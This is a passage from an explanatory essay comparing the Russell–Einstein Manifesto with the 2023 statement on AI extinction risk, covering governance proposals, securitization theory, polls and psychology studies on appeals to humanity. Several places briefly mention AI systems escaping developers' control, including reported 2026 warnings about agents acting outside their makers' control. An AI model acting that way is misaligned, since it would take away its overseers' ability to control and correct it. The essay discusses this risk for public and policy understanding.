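First, the leading developers should coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that absorbed many of the current efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how much the best systems' capabilities grew each year. Second, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, should eventually oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. Tracking computing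 power and electricity use would help it find the projects. Third, researchers had to learn how to make such systems safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

Altman and his colleagues also proposed that companies act first, voluntarily, followed by individual countries and then the international authority. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving countries to decide matters such as what an AI system may say. Weaker models would need no licences or audits. That exemption somewhat weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep small rivals out, although the company would have had a say in setting the threshold.

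Fortune (2023) discussed the proposal alongside an article by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who also called for international cooperation. Pichai said the United States and Europe in particular needed to work together, which leaves out China, whose absence would weaken such an agency the most.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them, while the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. An AI agency would have to start with the most advanced developers, who have the most to lose from inspection. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium, but AI inspectors would have to decide what to look for in a system, which is hard to do without the specific scenarios Cristianini demands.

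Altman and his colleagues did not propose that anyone stop, arguing that the benefits were too large, the cost of building such systems fell every year and more and more groups were trying. Stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail. But an authority able to find and inspect every large project would already have much of the information it needed to halt them. The argument is stronger against a permanent ban, which would have to hold as the technology became cheap, than against a pause.

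### Rivals named and unnamed

The 1955 signers had little choice but to mention the "titanic struggle between Communism and anti-Communism", because the war they feared would have grown out of it. They told both sides that neither could win any longer.

Most of the AI disasters that the 2023 signers worried about could happen without an enemy. A company on friendly terms with everybody could still build a system that escapes its control. Rivalry matters because it makes each developer hurry, and Roose noted that many of the leaders warning about the technology were "furiously racing" to build it faster than their competitors. The organisers of the March letter had written of "an out-of-control race" and asked for a pause, and few people at the leading laboratories signed. It is impossible to say whether the accusation or the request put people off. The 2023 sentence does not mention a race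 or ask for a pause, and three rival chief executives signed it.

The manifesto's paragraph about victory would also be harder to write if it were addressed to AI companies. Russell could argue that a nuclear war would leave no winner. OpenAI's leaders believed that superintelligence, if developed safely, would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today". A company that believes this and trusts its own caution can think that winning the race is good for everybody. To persuade it to slow down, critics have to show that the race makes a careful winner unlikely, which is a more complicated argument than describing London, New York and Moscow in ruins.

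Different kinds of institutions also controlled the two technologies. By July 1955 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons, so Russell could send his appeal to the people who controlled them. In 2023 private companies were building the most capable AI systems, while governments had indirect power over them through law, electricity supply and the trade in advanced chips. A text addressed to the three leading companies would have needed revising whenever a new competitor caught up, which may be a modest reason to name nobody.

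States may come to play a larger role. *High vs. Low AGI* considers what would happen if they directed advanced AI development into classified programmes, and *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the role of AI chips to that of uranium.

### When a danger becomes a matter of security

International relations scholars use the term securitization for what happens when somebody with authority says that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable, usually a state, and that only exceptional measures can save it. In their theory, if the audience accepts this, the government can do things that people would not normally allow. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which the number of deaths does not settle what counts as a security matter. If one country builds a power plant near the border and its smoke kills ten of the neighbour's citizens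 a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five, people would think bombing the launch site a possible response.

The theory's founders mostly studied states and similar groups, which readily see one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) proposed the term "macrosecuritization" for presenting a danger as a threat on a larger scale, such as to all of humanity. They had earlier thought it hard for such claims to find an audience. No one holds an office from which to address humanity as a president addresses a nation.

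The two warnings fit the theory to different degrees:

| | Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the danger | Ten scientists and a philosopher | AI researchers, executives and others |
| What is in danger | The human species | The human species |
| What endangers it | War with nuclear weapons | AI |
| Exceptional measure | Renouncing war, with limits on sovereignty | None |
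| Who must accept it | Governments, especially in the two blocs | Not specified |

The manifesto is nearly a complete attempt at macrosecuritization. Governments normally gain powers when they securitize something, such as the power to detain people without trial, but Russell and his co-signers wanted governments to give up the power to go to war.

The 2023 signers named a threat to human survival but asked only that reducing it be a priority alongside other risks, which is how governments handle road safety and flood defences. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) distinguishes a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain and concerns the conditions that make harm possible. The signers' phrase "mitigating the risk" uses the calmer language of risk. But the other risks they listed were pandemics and nuclear war, and governments have cited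 those two dangers to justify confining people to their homes and keeping large programmes secret. A reader who took "alongside" seriously could infer that AI justifies similar measures, even though the statement doesn't say so.

### Why great powers have often failed to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died ten weeks before the statement appeared, studied why appeals on behalf of humanity so rarely persuade states. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints summaries of his work. He thought there were two competing ways to see any technology that threatens everybody: as a danger to humanity, which states must meet by restraining themselves together, or as a danger to the nation, which must get ahead of its enemies. If the great powers agree on the first view, they can act. If they adopt the second, they fear one another more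 than the common danger.

His dissertation covered the attempt to place atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the treaty against biological weapons, and AI since 2014. He concluded that three things determine which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what political leaders believe.

By the time of the manifesto, the national story about the bomb had prevailed for nine years. Scientists could not alter the balance of power, so Russell tried to change what leaders believed. The manifesto opens by appealing to humans as a species, but its resolution makes a shrewd concession to the national story by asking governments to recognize that a world war cannot serve their own purposes. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that protecting humanity from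 nuclear war will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

Scholars disagree about how far such efforts have succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as at least a partial success, along with the treaty on biological weapons and the repair of the ozone layer. Hendrycks was more positive than either, telling the press that the world had "successfully cooperated" on nuclear risks. All three can be partly right, because states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and avoided nuclear war but still own thousands of warheads.

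In the AI debate, the national story had an early advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* said that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States "must win". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply, counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Governments can also use the national story to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance warning at a Paris summit about "hostile foreign adversaries" weaponizing AI, and argues that treating leadership in AI as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies can repeat the argument for their own reasons. Amazon told the US government that open markets and technological dynamism best served national security.

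*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests why this might work. People who use a chatbot every day have experience that contradicts talk of mortal danger, but they have no experience of the far more powerful systems that states may develop in secret, so claims about those systems meet little resistance. International rivalry also makes audiences readier to believe such claims. Because the 2023 signers did not say who should act, a minister could cite the risk of extinction to support a treaty or to argue that his own country must build the technology first.

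### Who is "humanity"?

There is an older suspicion that anybody who speaks for humanity is hiding something. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, gave the best-known version in *The Concept of the Political*. He argued that humanity cannot fight a war because it has no enemy, at least on this planet. In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity takes a word that belongs to everybody and uses it against its opponent, who then seems less than human. He concluded that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Schmitt's politics are a reason to distrust his motives, but his argument can be judged separately.

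Russell had once come close to doing what Schmitt criticized. In the 1940s he urged threatening the Soviet Union with war in order to save mankind, but only one side would have made that threat. The manifesto is much less open to Schmitt's charge, since its signers name no enemy and ask nobody to fight.

Hobson and Corry draw a milder lesson from Schmitt, that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains power, and that the result may be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also complain that treating everyone as one vulnerable population hides how unequally people face and produce extreme risks.

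Historians have had the same quarrel about climate change. In "The Climate of History" (2009), Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that humans have become a geological force, so historians need to think about the species as well as empires and capitalism. He accepted that rich countries had done most of the damage, but wrote that this crisis offered no lifeboats for the rich. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in 2014 that a small minority of people had built and profited from the fossil-fuel economy, and that the rich would have lifeboats for a long time.

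Chakrabarty's claim about lifeboats is stronger for extinction than for climate change, because nobody survives an extinction. The signers of 1955 wrote that "All, equally, are in peril", which is true of the final disaster, but the danger already present was unequal. The people of Rongelap and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* had suffered from the tests of a government they did not elect. Responsibility was unequal too. The United States had more to answer for than Sweden, but the resolution urges "the governments of the world" without distinguishing between them.

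In one paper, Sears compared eight leading states, found that only China, Russia and the United States could by themselves endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and discussed what their unequal power implied for their responsibility. A danger can therefore threaten everybody while a few governments owe most of the work. The 1955 signers had a reason not to say so, since assigning blame would have lost them signatures on one side or the other. The 2023 organisers had a similar reason, but their omission matters more. By calling for a "global priority", they asked countries with no AI industry to help with a risk that a few companies elsewhere are creating, and some of the people running those companies signed the request.

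The note Joliot-Curie attached to the manifesto partly answers Schmitt. He insisted that the limits on sovereignty must "be agreed by all and in the interests of all". Under the American plan that the Soviet Union rejected in 1946, no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet government expected to be outvoted. Joliot-Curie's condition would prevent one bloc from writing the rules and calling them humanity's, but it would also let any government block an agreement.

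The 2023 sentence has no such condition. Altman and his colleagues came closest to one in the OpenAI proposal, where they wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for AI systems. They added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

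## How has the public responded to the claim that AI extinction is a priority?

The 2023 sentence works well as a survey question because people can agree or disagree with it as written. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans whether they agreed with it on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after it was published, and a majority did. It is harder to tell how they understood the sentence or how much they cared.

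### Four surveys with the same wording

Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. Prolific's users aren't a cross-section of the country, so the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then combined those patterns with the known make-up of the adult population to predict how all adults would answer. If the sample had too many young graduates, for instance, and they disagreed more than other people, the correction would lower the estimate of disagreement. An online poll also misses people who never use the internet, but they are only about 7% of US adults.

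Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the sentence at a talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him on stage. Kestin and Soares compared their results with a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and with the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. For that survey, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) wrote to every Harvard undergraduate and analysed the replies of those who passed a reading check.

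| Date | Who answered | How the researchers found them | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Prolific, corrected to match the population | 59% (26% disagreed, 12% neutral) |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | YouGov | 70% |
| April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | Survey sent to all undergraduates | About 40% |
| March 2026 | 89 people at the Harvard talk | Volunteers who answered both before and after it | 93% before, 96% after |

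The percentages rise, fall and rise again, but this doesn't show that opinion changed, because each survey covered a different population. The most extreme example is the audience of about 180 people who chose to attend a talk on how AI could kill everyone. Before the talk began, the median respondent put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at about 50% if companies carried on largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their respondents selected themselves, but suggest that the gap between them and the national poll may partly reflect growing support as AI has advanced. That is possible, but a survey of people who wanted to attend this talk can't show it.

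The student figure is probably a little high for Harvard undergraduates as a whole. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree, and computer science students were slightly overrepresented among those who replied.

The two national polls are the easiest to compare, and their results differ by 11 points although they took place about a month apart. Opinion probably didn't change that fast. Polling voters rather than adults can affect the result, and so can the choice of answers. In the June poll, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, so 69% of those who took a side agreed. A pollster who offered no neutral option could therefore have reported nearly 70% agreement even if opinions were the same.

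### Why some people disagreed

Later in 2023 Rethink Priorities put the sentence to 1,101 new people on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) covers the 342 who disagreed. Two researchers sorted their comments into themes, and one comment could count under several:

- 36% thought that other priorities mattered more.
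- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms. One feared governments using AI "on their own people" more than a rogue system.
- 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".
- 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control, and another 8.8% mentioned its benefits.
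- 5% thought AI was incapable of causing such harm, often because it has no feelings or consciousness.

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". They had taken "alongside" in the strongest of its three senses, as a claim that AI matters as much as the other two dangers. Researchers have read it this way too. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students about the original sentence, but in their abstract they describe the 40% as believing that extinction risk deserves "the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war".

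Disagreement with the sentence is therefore a poor measure of opposition to reducing the risk. One respondent who rejected the comparison still called the risks of AI "worth considering". Agreement is ambiguous too, since some people may only have meant that somebody should look into the risk.

Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), and climate change came up particularly often. Some of the statement's supporters had defended leaving climate change off its list on tactical grounds. The respondents' comments suggest that including it would not necessarily have won over the young, because several of them objected to ranking AI with urgent dangers at all.

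David Moss, who wrote up the study, was struck by how many people saw no need to worry about AI now because it could not yet cause extinction. They may have assumed there would be time to respond later. Russell's readers could not easily make this objection, since hydrogen bombs already existed. The 2023 sentence does not mention timing, so readers who think the danger is a century away have to work out for themselves why to act early.

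The sample was small and unweighted, with an average age of about 34, so the percentages may not hold for all Americans who disagree. People also tend to invent reasons for opinions they already hold. Moss thought the comparison might provoke a backlash but might also help by showing how serious the danger is. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to show similar people the sentence with and without "pandemics and nuclear war", a kind of test he recommended.

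### Agreeing without worrying

In the June 2023 poll, 68% of US adults worried about the effects of AI on their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% must have both agreed and worried little. These answers are consistent, because people can want their government to prepare for earthquakes without worrying about earthquakes in their daily lives.

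The publicity around the statement hardly changed how much people worried. Rethink Priorities asked the same question in April and again in June, only days after the statement came out. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The June poll was too early to show any slower effect.

The answers about probability are harder to interpret. The average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. A minority of very high guesses pulled the average up. In April, when respondents chose from verbal options, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely", but in June only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. People who think something is not at all likely may still hesitate to type a zero, and on a scale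 from 0 to 100 they can easily pick a number that would frighten them if they took it literally. The researchers doubted that respondents fully understood what the probabilities implied.

It is also easy to agree that something should be "a priority" when you don't have to rank it against other problems. Surveys that ask people to rank problems give different results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, though many of them might still have agreed that AI extinction should be a global priority.

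### Fear of extinction in 2026

The large national polls of September 2026 followed a summer of warnings about AI agents acting outside their makers' control. Pollsters asked about the danger of AI, not whether reducing it should be a priority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

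The firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico two weeks earlier. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" answers, the figure falls to 37%. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, more than half of adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany also saw at least a moderate risk.

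Much of the apparent sharp rise in these numbers since 2023 may come from differences between the questions. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 15% in 2023 might well have called it "moderate" if that had been an option. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues described concern about losing control of AI as steady, at around 60% in various polls. When Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed despite the alarming news in between. Fear of extinction could still have grown, since that question was about everyday life.

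Americans were also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI itself, though the 2023 sentence covers both risks. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### Concrete harms or extinction?

Trippenbach and his co-authors think talk of extinction is the wrong way to get people to act. They want AI regulated and believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious motive for finding that messages about it fail. They point out that people hardly searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

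To test their view, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who liked the existential risk messages better than most groups did, the theme ranked fourth out of six.

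The method only ranks the messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Nobody in the survey actually signed a petition or contacted a representative. With only three messages for each theme, one badly written message can distort the theme's result. The authors noticed this with mental health, where one line about an AI therapist pulled down the average.

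In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own employment to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So messages about jobs might win the comparison and still not get anyone to write to a politician.

Trippenbach and his co-authors also hope that people who campaign over jobs or children will create demand for rules that reduce the larger risks. Whether this works depends on the rules. Independent audits of powerful models might help with both sets of concerns, but a ban on romantic chatbots for teenagers would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control.

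The 1955 signers faced a similar difficulty, having found "mankind" too abstract, but they had an advantage, which Trippenbach and his co-authors mention in a note. Many people who heard the early warnings about nuclear war had lived through the bombing of cities, and everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but there is no comparable memory for AI.

Messages about catastrophe can still change minds when people spend time on them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it. To check that one reading session could change views at all, they also gave 97 participants extracts from articles about the dangers of AI, one of which warned that it might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". These participants' views shifted substantially,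 while the descriptions of AI in human terms given to other groups made little or no difference.

At the Harvard talk, 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. In both studies people answered immediately after reading or listening, so the change may not have lasted. At Harvard they may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

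### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement also worried that warnings about extinction might draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how this became a quarrel between two loosely defined camps. Critics in the first say that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation and distracted regulators, academics and funders. People in the second reply that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also dispute the claim that their side gets more of the resources.

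Hendrycks answered this charge by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, "yes/and" rather than "either/or". That is true of societies in general, but a reader with ten minutes for the news or a ministry with money for one new office may still have to choose.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract readers from AI's present harms. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of the risks. Accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but did not make them less concerned about present harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said that people "consistently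 prioritize current threats" such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because the researchers compared large groups directly. It is weaker evidence about what happens after months of news coverage, or when people have to choose how to spend money. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

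It remains open whether warnings about extinction distract regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individuals but notes that it doesn't settle the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A minister could stay just as worried about biased algorithms and still give the only available slot in the legislative timetable to a bill on extinction.

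*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts from real harms. It argues that each step needs support. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the worry about extinction, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from those harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

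Bristow and colleagues note that the two camps support many of the same policies, so a law that one side wins may also serve the other. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. If the chance is negligible, any money spent on that risk is wasted, and evidence about readers' attention will not change that.

Members of the public seem able to keep both existential and more ordinary AI risks in mind. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did.

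### Who should manage the risk?

Members of the public have expressed clearer views on who should act than the signers of the 2023 sentence put in writing. More than half of the voters and experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts favoured technology companies, and voters were warier of national governments than the experts were. The expert figures are less reliable, because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part.

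Distrust of the companies was still strong two years later. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that same month, people still wanted companies to manage AI together with government, but doubted that companies would do it responsibly by themselves. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also found little confidence in either political party to manage AI, although eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

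Support for stopping AI development depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico's poll asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

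Public views on competition between countries over AI are mixed. Most Americans in the CBS survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Digi24 reports that in several of the six countries Politico polled, majorities would accept their own country falling behind if that meant a safer approach. A government could use the first poll alone to justify a race, or the second alone to justify holding back.

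## Does appealing to a common humanity change what people think or do?

No published experiment seems to have tested the manifesto's wording, for instance by showing one group the line "Remember your humanity" and another only the facts about fallout. Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu (2022), in *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, knew of only a few published studies that had tried to make people identify with the whole species, and those looked at relations between groups and international charity. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from psychologists who have measured attachment to humanity, tried to strengthen it, and studied how people judge extinction or react to frightening messages.

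### Measuring attachment to all humanity

*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) introduced the Identification With All Humanity scale. Each of its nine questions covers people in your community, people in your country and people all over the world. One question is how close you feel to each group, and another is how much you want to help its members when they are in need. Including the smaller groups lets researchers distinguish people who care about humanity in particular from people who claim to care about every group.

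High scorers tend to be less prejudiced in favour of their own group and more concerned about human rights and humanitarian crises abroad. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* reports international experiments with a similar measure, in which people who identified with the world cooperated more with neighbours, compatriots and foreigners. According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* (McFarland, Brown and Webb, 2013), the trait that people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust most often shared was a sense "of belonging to one human family".

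This attachment also exists outside rich Western countries. Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026) compared 45 countries in *Beyond WEIRD societies* and found fairly small differences, with the highest scores in India, South Africa and Ghana. They asked about "people all over the world" separately from "all humanity", partly because "humanity" can mean kindness and partly because the idea might seem abstract to some people. Russell had used the word's double meaning and had worried that the idea would seem abstract.

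These findings show that people who feel part of humanity behave differently from people who don't, but not that a text can give anyone that feeling. Something else, such as a generous temperament, might produce both the feeling and the behaviour. According to the British Psychological Society, McFarland and his colleagues predicted that neglected or spoiled children would not develop the feeling. If they are right, it depends at least partly on childhood, and a text addressed to adults may come too late to instil it.

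### Trying to raise it

Sparkman and colleagues tried to strengthen the feeling in two experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, when everyone faced a common danger. In the first, 297 students in Wisconsin looked at a picture for half a minute and wrote for three minutes. Some saw the Earth from space, or a drawing of the globe surrounded by human hands, and wrote about what it meant to be human and what they had in common with people all over the world. The others saw a house made of geometric shapes and wrote about triangles. The second experiment repeated the comparison with 378 adults across the United States, without the drawing of the globe.

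The researchers divided identification with humanity into two parts, a *bond* (feeling close to other people as fellow humans) and *concern* (caring about them and wanting to help). In the second experiment the exercise strengthened the bond by 0.24 standard deviations, a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had written about being human would have the stronger bond about 57% of the time. The first experiment gave similar figures, though they could have been due to chance. Concern did not change in either experiment.

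Behaviour didn't change either. Participants who had thought about humanity were no more willing to wear masks, keep their distance or get a booster vaccination. They could also raise money for people who needed masks or a lift to a vaccination site by doing a tedious number-searching task. In the second experiment they raised an average of $0.99, compared with $0.90 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

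Sparkman and colleagues' results show why correlations can mislead. In both experiments, as in earlier surveys, people who scored higher on the humanity scale were more willing to take precautions, but strengthening part of what the scale measures had no detectable effect on that willingness. The experiments were too small to detect very slight effects, and a few minutes of writing is a weak treatment. But another team, in a paper Sparkman and colleagues cite, ran 11 experiments using methods such as persuasion and educational activities, and also struggled to strengthen people's identification with the largest groups. One earlier study increased donations with the picture of the globe and hands, but the same picture did not increase them in Wisconsin.

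Sparkman and colleagues think their exercise failed to change behaviour because it strengthened people's bond with humanity but not their concern for it. Bond and concern roughly match the two meanings of "humanity" in the manifesto, the species and compassion. Russell's closing line relies on the first meaning to prompt the second. In these experiments, reminding people that they belonged to one species made them feel slightly closer to other people, but they cared no more about what happened to others.

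### One larger group

Social psychologists have a theory of how such an appeal might work between hostile groups. People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even when researchers have divided them by tossing a coin. In the 1990s Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues argued that if both sides come to see themselves as one larger group, they will extend this better treatment to former outsiders. Their theory, the common ingroup identity model, gives a testable form to Burke's idea that speakers persuade by identifying with their listeners.

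*Relationship between global identity and pro-environmental behavior and environmental concern*, a research review, illustrates the theory with football. Supporters who have been thinking of themselves as fans of the game, rather than of one club, are as likely to help a rival supporter as one of their own. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Mark Levine and colleagues in 2005, Manchester United supporters saw a stranger fall over. Those who had been thinking about their own club mostly ignored him if he wore a Liverpool shirt. Those who had been thinking about football in general usually helped the man in the Liverpool shirt, but were much less likely to help a man in a plain shirt.

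The supporters' new kindness extended to other football fans but not to the man in the plain shirt, which is a problem for Russell's appeal. Humanity, unlike "football fans", has no human outsiders, so an appeal to it may lack some of the force that makes smaller groups cohere. Sparkman and colleagues consider this as a possible reason their own attempt failed, though they point to other research in which people favoured their own group even with no rival group in view.

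The best evidence for Russell's approach comes from groups with a history of conflict. Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe reported in 2005 that Jewish North Americans were more willing to forgive Germans after reading about the Holocaust as humans attacking other humans rather than as Germans attacking Jews. The manifesto's signers asked for a similar change of view from East and West. But in 2011 Katharine Greenaway and colleagues found that appeals to common humanity made victims of historical atrocities more forgiving and also less willing to act together on their group's behalf. That supports critics who say talk of one humanity hides unequal responsibility. If the signers had persuaded the people of Rongelap to think of themselves only as members of the species, the islanders might have found it harder to demand compensation from the United States.

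### Robots as the outsiders

If a group needs outsiders, machines might serve. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, predicted that thinking about robots would make differences of race, religion or nationality seem smaller. They ran six studies with about 3,000 people in all. The first found that people who were more anxious about robots were somewhat less anxious about human outsiders, and the others were experiments:

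- In Study 2, 323 people read that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a fad. Those who read the first article were slightly less prejudiced, by about 0.2 standard deviations on each of three measures, one of which fell short of statistical significance.
- In Study 3, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants, gay people and people of another race or religion as, for example, their doctor or their child's spouse. Half also rated a humanoid robot in these roles. They rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale.
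- In Study 4, 729 people shared out bonuses in an imaginary community. When everybody in it was human, Black workers received an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29.
- In Study 5, 583 people wrote about robot workers, about a time when they had felt anxious, or about breakfast. Those who wrote about robots put themselves in the same category as more kinds of people, but they were no less prejudiced overall.
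- In Study 6, 607 White, Black and Hispanic Americans read a warning that robots might soon marry people and run for office, or a neutral introduction. Those who read the warning felt closer to humanity and rated other groups about 5 points higher out of 100.

Jackson and colleagues' combined estimate is that prejudice fell by 0.26 standard deviations, a change about as small as the change in bond that Sparkman and colleagues found. They registered their predictions for three of the studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The effect appeared in most of their experiments, but one team ran them all, and independent replications would be more convincing.

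Some of the results may also have a simpler explanation. After imagining a robot marrying their daughter, a person may find any human suitor more acceptable by comparison, without feeling any closer to humanity. Study 2 had no neutral article, so the reassuring version might have raised prejudice instead of the alarming one lowering it.

Outside the laboratory, automation seems to have the opposite effect. Jackson and colleagues found that, across 37 countries, prejudice grew more over 42 years in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* likewise describes competition for jobs straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people unite when they see robots as a rival group but become divided when they see them as an economic change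 that leaves fewer jobs.

If so, a warning about AI might create a sense of common humanity without appealing to it, as long as readers picture machines as a rival group. The 2023 sentence does little to encourage this, because a reader could as easily picture a terrorist using a chatbot, and then the outsider is another human being.

### Is extinction much worse than almost everyone dying?

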